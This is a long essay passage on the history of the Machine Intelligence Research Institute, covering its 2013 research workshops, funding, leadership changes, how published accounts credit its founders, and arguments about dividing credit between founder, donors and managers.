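Their system gives every sentence a probability, including sentences about the probabilities it gives. It can determine those probabilities to within any margin, however small, but never exactly. Take a sentence G that means "the system gives G a probability below one half". If the system gave G less than one half, it would also assign probability 1 to the statement that it had done so. That statement is G, so G would have a probability of 1, which is a contradiction. If it gave G more than one half, it would have to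 give G a probability of 0, which is also a contradiction. That leaves exactly one half, which is consistent. The system can establish that G's probability is between 0.499 and 0.501, but not whether it is slightly below one half, so it can't settle whether G is true.

This matters for Friendly AI because a machine that rewrites itself has to judge whether the new version will reason soundly. Suppose it trusts only what it can prove. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove in general that everything it proves is true, so it has trouble approving a successor that reasons exactly as it does. MIRI called this the "Löbian obstacle" and hoped that a system that used probabilities might overcome it. The November result was far from achieving this, because it established only that suitable probabilities exist, and no program can calculate them all.

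### From four participants to thirty-five

MIRI held five more workshops in 2013. It expected most to cost only about $5,000 each, so it could try out many people and problems before hiring anyone. The table combines dates from Timelines with details from the research post in MIRI's *2013 in Review*.

| Workshop | Participants | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 11–18, 2012 | 4 | Probability and self-reference | A way around Tarski's theorem |
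| April 3–24, 2013 | 12, of whom 5 stayed throughout | As many open problems as possible | Progress on three of them |
| July 8–14, 2013 | 8 | Machines that reason about themselves | Less progress per day than in April |
| September 7–13, 2013 | 11 | Decision theory | Several new test problems |
| November 23–29, 2013 (Oxford) | 11 | As in July | Groundwork for December |
| December 14–20, 2013 | 13 | As in July | Seven short reports |

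Each of the 2013 workshops opened with a day or two of tutorials, and then the participants worked on the problems together. According to *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, results had often taken a long time to appear even as drafts, so the December group set aside time during the week and just after it to write rough drafts.

Thirty-five researchers attended at least one of the five. Fifteen had doctorates, but only three were university faculty, and almost all were under 30 and had few publications. MIRI wanted more experienced people, who would know more of the existing mathematics and be better at getting papers through peer review. When Muehlhauser approached leading researchers, their most common complaint was that the work was not formal or clear enough to follow without more effort than they wanted to make.

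In March 2013, MIRI put up a web page recommending courses and textbooks for people who wanted to do its kind of mathematics. Nate Soares, a Google employee, studied several of the books and came to the December workshop. Muehlhauser wrote that Soares could not have attended in 2013 otherwise. MIRI offered him a job soon after the workshop.

### Who did which part

Yudkowsky chose most of the problems. In his review, Muehlhauser defines "Friendly AI research" for most purposes as whatever Yudkowsky thought of as Friendly AI research. Yudkowsky had worked out early versions of many of the problems between 2003 and 2009, sometimes with Herreshoff, and the two had studied the Löbian obstacle in the summer of 2009. But Muehlhauser found earlier related work by other people for every problem he described.

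Other people did much of the solving. The review credits the three lines of work that advanced most in April 2013 to Christiano, to Patrick LaVictoire and to Benja Fallenstein, a mathematics student in Vienna. None of them was on MIRI's full-time staff at the time. Writing up the problems also took time, about two months of researchers' time for one paper, so MIRI tried having Yudkowsky describe a problem informally on Facebook while Rob Bensinger and several others turned his notes into readable posts.

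The managers handled the recruiting and the arrangements. Yudkowsky was the only researcher among MIRI's five full-time employees at the end of 2013. The others were Muehlhauser, Louie Helm, Malo Bourgon and Alex Vermeer. According to the operations post of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, they moved the office to downtown Berkeley, partly to make hosting workshops easier, and won an exemption from the yearly limit on H-1B work visas, which made it easier to hire foreigners. Muehlhauser ran the logistics at some of the workshops himself. He later thought he should have delegated this, even to someone who did it slightly less well, because such jobs took time he needed for strategy.

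He defended having four administrators for one researcher. He argued that good managers were easier to find than people who could do this research, so a researcher should never have to write a grant proposal or organize an event.

A few donors paid for a large part of the work. The fundraising post in MIRI's *2013 in Review* lists income of about $1.66 million. Nearly a third came from a single gift by Jed McCaleb, which MIRI valued at $525,000. He gave it in XRP, the currency of Ripple, the payment network he had created. Muehlhauser wrote that the gift let the research program grow faster than he had planned. Thiel gave $250,000, and he or his foundation gave about as much again in 2014. At least $1.1 million of Thiel's reported total cannot be dated from earlier records, and these two gifts would account for up to $500,000 of that.

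Muehlhauser has the strongest claim to credit for the decision to concentrate on mathematics, though he said only that he had helped with it. The institute had wanted to do this since before his appointment. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, in the April 2013 newsletter, he told supporters that the new focus had been the institute's goal "for roughly a decade". In March 2010, when Vassar led the institute, Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and more than a dozen others met for a workshop on decision theory. Much of the later progress in that field came from a mailing list that grew out of the workshop, and people who did not work for the institute made most of it.

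Muehlhauser estimated that MIRI published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all its earlier years combined. This is plausible because he listed only a few nontechnical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three somewhat technical papers from before 2013. The 2013 output was also modest, since seven of that year's ten technical papers and reports were very short. He wrote that, counting unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress before 2013 than MIRI and its workshops made that year. The research therefore began before the managers got it written down and brought in more people to do it.

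MIRI also continued some outreach. It kept paying Yudkowsky while he wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction about clear thinking, and it handed out more than 2,500 paperback copies of the opening chapters. When someone first donated or did something else useful, Muehlhauser usually asked how they had found MIRI. The most common answer was the story, followed by the Sequences.

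### Hiring and the technical agenda

By mid-2014, AI researchers who had heard about the dangers were starting to ask what they or their students could work on, according to MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014). MIRI could not yet give them a good answer. It had also learned from its workshops that newcomers needed better tutorials and more time before they could contribute much. It therefore planned to publish an overview of its research problems and to limit its workshops mainly to people who already knew those problems.

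Soares and Fallenstein joined the staff in April 2014, and LaVictoire in March 2015. All three came through the workshops, although the institute already knew Fallenstein, who had become an unpaid or part-time research associate in 2012. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) counts 14 technical papers and reports for the year and only one research workshop. About 85 people had attended workshops that outside groups ran with MIRI's support. MIRI also published 54 interviews with experts, most of which it had begun before deciding to do fewer.

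The institute raised $1,237,557 in 2014, short of its ambitious goal of $1.7 million but more than the $947,787 it spent. Muehlhauser had wanted the research program to grow faster, and he blamed its slower growth mostly on having too few staff to start new recruiting projects, so money was evidently not the main limit that year.

MIRI prepared its technical agenda for the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The overview paper, *Aligning superintelligence with human interests*, explained which problems MIRI wanted solved and why, and supporting papers covered them in more detail. One was about "corrigibility", which means that a machine does not resist when people try to correct it or switch it off. Soares contributed to six of the agenda's papers in his first year. He also put together a study guide for students who wanted to join the research.

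Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Soares attended the conference, which produced an open letter and a document on research priorities. Soares said the document cited MIRI's agenda extensively. He later called the conference the "turning point" at which leading academics began to pay attention to AI risk.

The agenda gave MIRI something to offer those academics, but other people had brought them together. In his review, Muehlhauser credited the surge of public interest in 2014 mostly to others, including the new institutes and Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared that year. This suggests that he had been right to leave publicity to them. But Soares thought that years of movement-building by MIRI and its supporters had also contributed a good deal to the interest, and most of that work came before the change of strategy.

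### The handover to Soares

On May 6, 2015, Muehlhauser announced that he was leaving for a research position at GiveWell, whose co-founder had advised donors three years earlier not to support the institute. In MIRI's *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015), he recalled that he had been reluctant to give up research when the board asked him to take over in 2011. He and the rest of the board unanimously chose Soares to succeed him, starting on June 1. Soares had joined the staff little more than a year before, so the board was again promoting a recent arrival, as it had in 2011. He had led a robotics team and two volunteer theaters and co-founded "a startup or two", but had never held a professional leadership role.

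Soares wrote that MIRI had improved greatly under Muehlhauser. Krakovna (2015), writing on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *MIRI’s New Executive Director*, said Muehlhauser had done "an awesome job". These were farewell messages from a chosen successor and a friendly organization, so the praise on its own is weak evidence of how well he led MIRI.

Soares was more specific when he took questions online that June. He agreed that the old institute had made some obvious mistakes, and listed lessons that Muehlhauser had tried to pass on: automate or outsource routine work, always work on whatever is holding the organization back most, and rely less on your own theories than on advice from people who have done something similar. Muehlhauser had followed the last of these in his 2012 reforms. Soares meant to deal more with mainstream academics, but thought Muehlhauser would probably have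 done the same once the research team had grown.

Soares said MIRI was short of people rather than money at the time. His own promotion had made the shortage slightly worse. MIRI had four full-time technical researchers in March 2015 and three in June. A fourth, Jessica Taylor, was due to start in August.

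## How published accounts describe the founding and the management

On August 15, 2012, nine months after he became executive director, Luke Muehlhauser took questions on a Reddit forum about the future. In his introduction, he described the Singularity Institute as "founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2000" and left out the Atkinses. This was part of a friendly greeting, and he probably gave it little thought, but most people who know anything about the founding will have learned it from brief mentions like this one.

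Eleven other short descriptions, written between about 2001 and 2026, can be compared with his. They were found by searching for the institute and for Yudkowsky, and most come from volunteer-edited reference works or from organizations close to the institute. That makes them useful for tracing how a wording spread, but not for estimating what share of everything written about the institute leaves out the Atkinses.

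### From founders to funders

At first, nobody signed as "founder". In a September 2000 exchange on the Extropians' list, Brian Atkins signed as "Director" and Yudkowsky as "Research Fellow". The institute's early web page, which Timelines quotes, used the narrow legal word "incorporated" and listed Brian, Sabine and Yudkowsky in alphabetical order. The page mentions the tax exemption, so it dates from April 2001 or later.

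In 2005, the online encyclopedia entry *Yudkowsky* named two founders, Yudkowsky and the "internet entrepreneur" Brian Atkins. By April 2011 the encyclopedia had added Sabine Atkins, and its entry *Singularity Institute* credited Yudkowsky and "Internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins". This was more accurate about the founding but probably wrong to call Sabine an internet entrepreneur, since her background was in office work. The editors seem to have applied Brian's description to her as well.

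An October 2015 profile of MIRI by the Future of Life Institute uses the same odd label. It names Yudkowsky as the founder and describes MIRI as "initially funded by Internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins", whom earlier accounts had described as founders. The writer had probably read the encyclopedia, or something based on it, though MIRI may also have used the phrase itself.

A later copy of the encyclopedia's entry, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, says that Yudkowsky founded the institute "with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins". The access dates in its citations suggest that somebody rewrote the entry in late August 2018. The founding sentence has three footnotes: the Future of Life Institute's profile, a 2014 Financial Times article, and *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker article about Nick Bostrom. The funding clause could come from any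 of them, but the profile is the most likely source because it calls Yudkowsky "largely self-educated" and the new entry calls him "mostly self-educated".

If that is right, someone adapted a sentence from an earlier version of the encyclopedia's entry, the description of the Atkinses' role changed along the way, and the encyclopedia's editors then treated the sentence as outside evidence.

The lack of published sources could explain the rewrite without any ill will toward the Atkinses. In the 2011 entry, the founding date had a footnote, and Yudkowsky's name had one citing a 2007 news report, but the Atkinses' names had none. The entry carried a notice at the top, dated July 2010, that it needed more citations and that editors might remove unsourced material. Anyone looking for a published source for each claim would have found plenty about Yudkowsky, who gave talks and interviews, while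 the best evidence for the Atkinses was on the institute's own web page and in old mailing lists.

The new wording is true, since they did provide the money, but it leaves out their part in incorporating and governing the institute. A reader would take them for patrons like Thiel. Whoever rewrote the entry also dated the institute's concern with risk to 2005, although its first tax returns already gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly" AI. The reviser evidently made little use of the early documents. The funding clause was still there in late 2026, even though the entry's opening by then called Yudkowsky a "co-founder".

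### Where the three founders survived

The older version is still in use. MIRI writes on its current history page that Yudkowsky founded the institute "along with Brian and Sabine Atkins". The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, also credits all three on its reference page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* and lists the Atkinses first.

Other writers imply there were several founders without naming anyone besides Yudkowsky. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, calls him "one of the early founders". *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an irreverent wiki biography, says he "cofounded" the institute.

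Databases give the least complete accounts of the founding. Google's summary box for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists only Yudkowsky under "Founder". Its description of the institute comes from the encyclopedia, and the founder's name may too. An entry like this looks more complete than a sentence would, because readers have no reason to suspect that anyone is missing.

Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2026) listed Yudkowsky as the founder. On March 31, 2026, an AI model compared this with a source whose wording matches MIRI's history page, and rated the claim only "partial" because the source had "three co-founders". An automatic check could therefore find the omission of the other co-founders if it had a source that still named everyone.

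| Date | Account | Founders | The Atkinses' role in the founding sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 or later | The institute's early page, in Timelines | All three | Incorporators |
| 2005 | *Yudkowsky* | Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins | Brian a founder, Sabine not named |
| 2011 | *Singularity Institute* | All three | Founders |
| 2012 | Muehlhauser | Yudkowsky | Not named |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Yudkowsky | Funders |
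| 2018 or later | *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* | Yudkowsky | Funders |
| 2021 or earlier | *Eliezer Yudkowsky* | Yudkowsky and unnamed others | Not named |
| 2022 or later | EA Forum | All three | Founders |
| 2024 | Google | Yudkowsky | Not named |
| 2026 | MIRI | All three | Founders |
| 2026 | Longterm Wiki | Yudkowsky | Not named |
| Undated | Alignment Forum | Yudkowsky and unnamed others | Not named |

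Seven of the twelve accounts describe Yudkowsky as one of several founders, and five describe him as the only one. Those five are not independent, since two of them probably drew on a third, the encyclopedia. Mentions of the other founders did not decline steadily over time. Writers who relied on the institute's own pages tended to name all three founders, but Muehlhauser, who was running the institute, was a major exception.

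### Managers in office and out of it

The next table compares managers with donors in the five accounts that cover the institute's history at some length.

| Account | Emerson | Vassar | Muehlhauser | Thiel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Yudkowsky*, 2005 | Executive director | Not yet president | Not yet involved | Not yet a donor |
| *Singularity Institute*, 2011 | Not named | President | Not named (he became an intern that month) | Donor, adviser and Summit moderator |
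| *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2018 or later | Not named | Not named | Not named | Funder of the Summit |
| MIRI, 2026 | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Timelines | Executive director | President | Executive director | Donor and adviser |

The encyclopedia's editors named managers while they were in office and removed them afterward. The 2005 entry named Emerson, but by 2011, when Vassar had the job, it no longer did. After the 2018 rewrite, the box of key people listed only Yudkowsky, although Nate Soares was executive director. By late 2026 editors had added Soares and Malo Bourgon to the box, but Emerson, Vassar and Muehlhauser still appeared nowhere in the entry.

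This is a sensible way to edit an encyclopedia, because most readers want to know who is in charge now. But after twenty years of such edits, the entry names only one permanent figure and the current manager, and the permanent figure seems responsible for everything that happened in between.

The 2011 entry described Thiel's first matching challenge. The later copy mentions only his funding of the Summit and omits his gifts to the institute itself. With so few accounts, one can conclude only that the editors of this one encyclopedia kept a famous donor in the entry and removed three managers from it.

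MIRI's history page names no donors except the Atkinses, who appear as founders, so there is no reason to read Thiel's omission as a response to his later attacks. The page names Yudkowsky when it describes his change of mind about AI and the essays that led to LessWrong. It credits management work to the organization instead, saying that "MIRI" organized the Summit and ran workshops and that "MIRI leadership" chose a new direction. Soares managed the institute for eight years, but the page mentions him only as Yudkowsky's co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After 2018, the encyclopedia's editors similarly listed three of Soares's papers but not his job.

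The two histories name individuals for their writing but attribute organizational work to the institute. A manager who also wrote could be named as an author.

Timelines is the clear exception. Its overview divides most of the period from 2004 into the "tenures" of Emerson, Vassar, Muehlhauser and Soares. It leaves the details of Vassar's tenure blank but credits Muehlhauser with "significantly turning MIRI around". Its sources for that judgment are Muehlhauser's own list of improvements, one LessWrong commenter, and Soares, whom Muehlhauser had helped to choose as his successor. The judgment is probably right, but Muehlhauser and Soares both had an interest in it.

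Timing helps to explain why Emerson and Vassar fared so badly. Timelines counts 29 academic works mentioning MIRI under its present name in 2013 and 138 in 2020. The count misses works that used only the old name, so it exaggerates the growth. Still, many people who have written about the institute must have discovered it after both men had left, when Yudkowsky was still there to be interviewed.

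### Journalism and books

The recent journalism and books that touch on this history are mostly about Thiel or DeepMind. They show the roles in which people from the institute become known to a wider public. They name Thiel because he is all or part of their subject, so they are not evidence that reporters in general prefer donors to managers.

| Work | Person from this history | Role |
|---|---|---|
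| Big Think's coverage of the 2010 Summit | Vassar | Speaker on the future of humanity |
| Sam Frank's 2015 Harper's article | Vassar, Thiel and Tallinn | Founders and investor in MetaMed |
| Gizmodo on Thiel's 2025 lectures | Thiel and Yudkowsky | Patron and the man whose career he made possible |
| Reason on the same lectures | Thiel and Yudkowsky | Critic and target |
| Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, as a reviewer retells it | Yudkowsky and Thiel | The man who made an introduction and the investor he introduced |

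None of the passages in the table describes the founding, and none presents anyone, even Vassar, as the manager of a charity. The people who organized the Summit have no obvious place in a history of DeepMind, since readers don't need to know who arranged the event to understand the company.

Scientific American's older interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* treats the institute as a detail of Yudkowsky's life. It introduces him as a self-taught theorist who "is no one's follower". The interviewer admits that their 2008 conversation went badly because he took Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. For more on Yudkowsky's background and interests, he refers readers to Yudkowsky's personal website or to MIRI's. The interview is about Yudkowsky's ideas, so it reasonably leaves out details such as who kept MIRI's accounts.

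Management is also hard to write about, because it gives a reporter less vivid material than Yudkowsky predicting the end of the world. When a Reddit reader asked Muehlhauser in 2012 about his daily work, he joked that it was thrilling to watch: "it's me on a laptop, all day". He answered hundreds of emails, with some breaks for meetings. He also aimed to hire more managers so that he and Louie Helm would have more time to raise money.

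Coverage of the 2025 book probably shows the same tendency. A co-founder of the institute wrote the book with the man who was executive director from 2015 to 2023, so a profile of either could easily have covered how the institute was run. But the book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and an interviewer with an hour would naturally ask about that.

### The 2023 change of leadership

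In 2023 the institute admitted that its job titles had been misleading about who did what. Bourgon, who had helped organize the mathematical workshops ten years earlier, went from chief operating officer to chief executive, and Soares went from executive director to president. According to MIRI, the arrangement began as a trial in February and became official in June. Timelines instead dates the change to April.

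MIRI explained that the change was "partly an attempt to better reflect long-standing realities". For many years Soares had concentrated on research and broad strategy while Bourgon handled much of the organization's daily management. Soares called the change "in large part an enshrinement of the status quo". As an example of Bourgon's work, he said that during the pandemic Bourgon had acquired a house in the country for all the staff who wanted to leave the cities and had it running smoothly.

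Bourgon's promotion partly recognized work he was already doing, but it also gave him new authority, including a bigger say in the institute's direction. Soares wrote that morale had been low and that for some years he had seen few hopeful paths. Public alarm about AI had since opened up new political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to use them.

At the same time, two colleagues received titles that matched the work they were already doing. Alex Vermeer became chief operating officer, in charge of the operations team he had been running "for some time". Jimmy Rintjema, who had joined in 2015 and gradually taken over finances and personnel, became chief financial officer.

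The same announcement named Yudkowsky chair of the board in place of Edwin Evans, to reflect "the de facto reality that his views get a large weight" in the institute's direction. Evans stayed on as a board member. Before 2023, therefore, job titles understated both Bourgon's part in running MIRI and Yudkowsky's part in steering it.

The two men's formal positions still differed a great deal. MIRI called Bourgon chief executive rather than executive director because it reserves "director" for board members. He wasn't one, so he ran the institute without a vote on the board that could replace him. He did get some say over research, since he, Soares and Yudkowsky disagreed about which technical work was most promising and the board gave each of them a budget for it.

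Gretta Duleba, the institute's new communications manager, wrote the announcement and thanked Bourgon for helping with it. Organizations are also usually generous about people they have just promoted. Soares's statement is much better evidence, because he had held the top post for eight years and could have kept the credit for running MIRI, but gave much of it to Bourgon. His statement also fits Bourgon's administrative work in 2013.

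The case is also hard to fit into histories organized around managers. In its overview, Timelines assigns the years from 2015 onward to Soares and credits him with moving MIRI forward, without mentioning Bourgon. Amy Willey Labenz's 2010 reforms similarly fall within a period it labels as Vassar's tenure.

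## Arguments for and against crediting the founder with the organization

Accounts that credit Yudkowsky with the whole institute seldom give their reasons. Spelled out, the reasoning would run roughly like this:

1. The institute's purpose and early ideas were Yudkowsky's.
2. Donors and staff came because of those ideas.
3. The institute could have replaced its managers, but it could not have replaced Yudkowsky.
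4. The institute's achievements are therefore chiefly his.

A rival argument is that the achievements belong chiefly to the three people who created the institute, the donors who paid for it, and the managers who slowly turned it into a working charity.

The founder-centered argument starts well but gets weaker with each step.

### Whose ideas they were

Nobody else has a serious claim to the ideas the institute started with. According to Timelines, in the seven months before the institute was incorporated, Yudkowsky released the plan that named it, a statement called "The Singularitarian Principles", and a technical paper on building the machine. There is no known comparable work by Brian or Sabine Atkins.

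But Yudkowsky's ideas were not enough to fund salaries. His plan had been public for almost three years in November 2002, when the Atkinses' withdrawal left his fellowship with only four months of funding. A defender can reply that the ideas eventually attracted other money. The tax returns that Reinhart studied in *SIAI* show grants to Yudkowsky for AI work in 2003 and 2004.

The early ideas also differ somewhat from what people now value. In 2000 the founders wanted to build a superhuman AI as soon as they could, whereas the institute's admirers mostly praise it for warning about such machines and studying how to make them safe. Yudkowsky can claim much of the credit for this change too, since MIRI attributes the original change of mind to him. Later changes owed more to others, such as Muehlhauser and his colleagues, who consulted more than twenty advisers before they committed the institute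 to mathematics in 2013. The first premise is therefore true of the founding, but it is weaker support for crediting Yudkowsky with what the institute chose to do a decade later.

### Why donors and staff came

Yudkowsky's writing clearly brought in many of the institute's supporters, including Jaan Tallinn and many of the visiting fellows. When Muehlhauser asked new supporters how they had found MIRI, the two most common answers were works by Yudkowsky. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser judged that the Sequences and the Harry Potter story had done more to make people aware of AI risk than a set of clear academic papers normally would. Even Karnofsky, who advised donors not to give, wrote that he had never dealt with Yudkowsky but greatly enjoyed his writings.

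Others became involved in different ways. Muehlhauser said the Summit had brought in Tomer Kagan, the donor and board member, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who went on to write two papers about the singularity. Vassar helped arrange the matching money in 2007. Muehlhauser himself applied only because Louie Helm called and persuaded him.

Karnofsky suspected that Thiel and Kurzweil supported the institute for the sake of the Summit, or to encourage ambitious technology in general, and not because they cared much about Friendly AI. This can't explain Thiel's first gift, which came before the first Summit, but it could explain some of the later ones.

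A defender might say that the Summit only brought people together, and that the ideas persuaded them. This is probably true of some attendees, although many of the ideas they heard were Kurzweil's. The institute was also paying Yudkowsky while he wrote most of the Sequences and the Harry Potter story, so anyone who came through those writings came partly because of the donors and the managers who raised the money.

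Muehlhauser asked how people first heard of the institute, which may not be what led them to donate. Someone who read the story in 2010 and donated in 2013 after a matching-funds appeal would still have named the story.

The second premise is therefore true of most supporters whose reasons are known. The exceptions matter, though, because one of them later managed the institute and another sat on its board.

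### Who could have been replaced

Five people held the top management post between 2004 and 2023, and the institute survived each handover, with Yudkowsky there throughout. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that Yudkowsky had spent far more time than anyone else on the mathematical parts of Friendly AI, and that very few people were available to recruit as researchers. Both points suggest that the institute would have struggled to replace him.

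The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the institute had to replace managers who left but never had to replace Yudkowsky. It is impossible to know how a search for his substitute would have gone. His long stay is evidence that he wanted to remain and that the board, on which he had a vote, wanted to keep him.

An argument that someone was replaceable should say who would have replaced them, and when. Amy Willey Labenz is the most plausible alternative to Muehlhauser in November 2011. She had already introduced monthly board meetings and financial reports, and she would probably have put the accounts in order, but there is no particular reason to think she would have sold the Summit and turned the institute toward mathematics.

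It is hard to name anyone else who could have managed the institute in 2003. After Yudkowsky told supporters that it needed an executive director, the institute took almost a year to appoint one, and more than seven years after that to find someone who would set up a proper donor database. Muehlhauser thought good managers were easier to find than good researchers. He may have been right in general, but the institute had found good managers very hard to find.

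Nick Bostrom is the obvious example of someone who might have done similar work without Yudkowsky. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes how Bostrom got his own research group at Oxford. Another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, told him that a donor named Martin planned to fund research on the future, and Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom's institute. Yudkowsky does not appear in this account, so Bostrom's group would probably have existed without him.

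A university group could not have done everything that the Singularity Institute did. Muehlhauser quotes Bostrom as saying that such a group could more easily interest academics and policymakers, while the institute was freer to hire people with unusual backgrounds and to build a popular following like LessWrong's. Bostrom might have replaced Yudkowsky as an academic advocate, but probably not as the writer who brought in thousands of readers. By 2013 other people were solving many of Yudkowsky's mathematical problems, though he had chosen most of them.

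Yudkowsky was thus very hard to replace as a writer and, at first, as a researcher, but he said himself that he was easy to improve on as a manager. The third premise is too broad because it treats him and the managers as interchangeable candidates for one job.

### Why shares of credit do not add up

Even if there would have been no institute without Yudkowsky, it would not follow that its achievements are chiefly his. In the earlier example of the orchard trust, Ruth's pamphlet gave the trust its purpose, Mei paid for the land, and Tom, who had filed the papers, went on to manage it. Together they saved 100 varieties of apple. If either Ruth or Mei had been missing, there would have been no orchard. Without Tom as manager, volunteers would have run it less well and saved 60.

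| Who is missing | Varieties saved | Loss compared with 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 |
| Ruth | 0 | 100 |
| Mei | 0 | 100 |
| Tom, as manager | 60 | 40 |

The three losses add up to 240, although the trust saved only 100 varieties, because losses of this kind overlap whenever two people are both necessary. A biographer of Ruth could truthfully write that the trust would have saved nothing without her, and so could a biographer of Mei. Either would be wrong to conclude that the other woman deserved no credit.

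Some methods force the shares to add up. One, called the Shapley value, has the three join the trust one at a time, credits each with the increase that follows, and averages the results over every possible order. If Ruth comes first, then Mei, then Tom, Ruth gets 0, Mei gets 60 and Tom gets 40. Averaging over all six orders gives Ruth and Mei 43⅓ each and Tom 13⅓. This is a reasonable way to divide a prize, but it does not uncover a true division that already existed. Nobody knows the numbers needed to apply it to the institute.

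The loss from removing one person depends partly on whether someone else would have stepped in. Suppose that if Mei had refused, a cousin would have paid for a smaller plot, and the trust would have saved 70 varieties. The loss without Mei is now 30 varieties instead of 100, although she gave the same amount of money.

This can be used to defend the founder-centered argument. If other donors and managers were easy to find and another Yudkowsky was not, the institute depended more on him than on any one of them. But the argument then relies entirely on its third premise, which is true of only some of his work. It also compares him with one person at a time. The institute could probably have survived losing any one of Thiel, Zahra or Evans, but if it had lost all its donors, it would have had to stop paying everyone, including Yudkowsky.

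### The organizational argument under the same test

The case for the managers has a similar weakness, because it rests on the assumption that whoever was in charge while the institute grew made it grow.

Income rose under Emerson, Vassar and, until 2013, Muehlhauser. They were very different managers, and most of the evidence about Vassar's administration is unfavorable, so something other than management was probably helping. Kurzweil's best seller appeared in 2005, and interest in the subject grew through the following decade. Thiel was giving to several futurist causes, and in 2006 he pledged far more to research on aging than he is known to have given the institute that year. Muehlhauser credited the surge of public interest in 2014 mostly to other people.

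Some of the money depended on luck. Jed McCaleb's gift in the cryptocurrency XRP made up almost a third of MIRI's income in 2013, and MIRI also lists among its major supporters an anonymous investor in Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, who gave in 2017. MIRI's managers didn't make those currencies valuable, but they can take some credit for having an organization that could use such gifts.

The executives have a better claim to changes that outside interest could not have caused. A popular book about AI may bring in donations, but someone at the organization has to set up a donor database and check the bank statements. Most of the changes on Muehlhauser's 2012 before-and-after list are of this kind. He wrote the list himself, but a little outside evidence supports part of it. In July 2012 he said that the books were not ready for an audit, and MIRI later published an independent accountant's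 review for that year. A review is less thorough than an audit, but an accountant can't do one without usable books.

Praise from colleagues is much weaker evidence. Soares and Krakovna praised Muehlhauser when he left in 2015, but they would probably have written something similar about a merely adequate manager.

Muehlhauser's reply to Karnofsky also supports the organizational argument. Karnofsky had suggested that donors hold back their money, perhaps for a better organization. Muehlhauser replied that reforming the institute was probably easier than starting again, because it had already attracted attention, donors and able people, and had learned how to run a very unusual kind of charity. If so, part of what the institute had built belonged to the organization and would have survived the loss of any one person. Muehlhauser admitted that the institute had also acquired some bad reputation,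 which a new charity could have avoided.

### Credit and blame

Whoever takes credit for building an organization should also accept responsibility for its failures, so anyone who credits Vassar with the institute's growth should hold him partly responsible for the theft discovered in 2009. The theft came to 22 percent of that year's budget of $541,080, and Karnofsky called it "a major failure of hiring and/or internal controls".

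If the institute was chiefly Yudkowsky's achievement, then the unwatched bank accounts and the missing donor records were chiefly his failures, which few founder-centered accounts mention. Blaming him seems unfair, since he was a research fellow who said he had no talent for management. But it would be just as odd to credit him with the Summit, which other people organized, and excuse him from the bookkeeping because other people did it. As a board member, he shares some responsibility for both.

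It is also unclear whether the institute's main achievement was good. In 2012, Karnofsky thought its work on Friendly AI would most likely have no effect on the risk of human extinction, but would increase the risk if it had any effect. He may have been wrong, but if he was right, the person who deserves the most credit for the institute's work is also the most responsible for any harm it caused.

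### The Matthew effect

Social scientists have been studying how people misjudge credit for a long time, and three of their ideas bear on the institute.

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton described how famous scientists get too much credit while unknown ones get too little for comparable work. He named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have are given more. His evidence came largely from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. One chemist had noticed that readers of his joint papers tended to remember him and forget his co-authors. Some laureates left their names off joint papers to protect their younger colleagues.

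The theory predicts that Yudkowsky would get more of the credit for the institute's shared work as he became better known. Descriptions of the founding partly fit this. The encyclopedia listed the Atkinses as founders in 2011 and only as funders after 2018, but the accounts as a whole do not show a steady decline in the credit given to them. Merton also found that junior scientists could recover lost credit if they later did important work of their own, because people then reconsidered the earlier collaboration. Neither Brian nor Sabine Atkins is known for later work on AI, so few writers have had a reason to reconsider their role.

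In other respects, the theory fits less well. Merton compared people who had done the same kind of work, such as scientists who wrote a paper together, whereas Yudkowsky wrote essays and Emerson ran an office. Anyone who says Yudkowsky gets too much credit must first decide how much an essay is worth compared with a well-run office, and Merton's theory doesn't help with that. Yudkowsky was also not famous in 2000, so fame can explain why later writers forgot the Atkinses, but not why Goertzel left them out within two months of the founding.

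Merton also gives the founder's side one of its best arguments, which is that eminent people do something useful when they focus attention. He thought many of Freud's ideas had occurred to other people, but it took Freud to make psychologists consider them together. Yudkowsky did something similar for an idea he had inherited from I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge. A well-known name also helps busy readers choose what to read. Merton cites a study in which the author's identity accounted for 15 to 23 percent of psychologists' choices. *The role of the Matthew effect in science* (2006) asks why scientists go on giving credit in this way when even the people who benefit consider it a misallocation. If Merton is right about attention, they may do so partly because some of the extra credit is deserved.

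He also sensibly trusted the laureates on this subject because they had gained from the effect and had no grievance to air. By that standard, Emerson's correction about Thiel and Soares's remarks about Bourgon are among the best evidence about the institute, since each man was giving credit away.

### The romance of leadership

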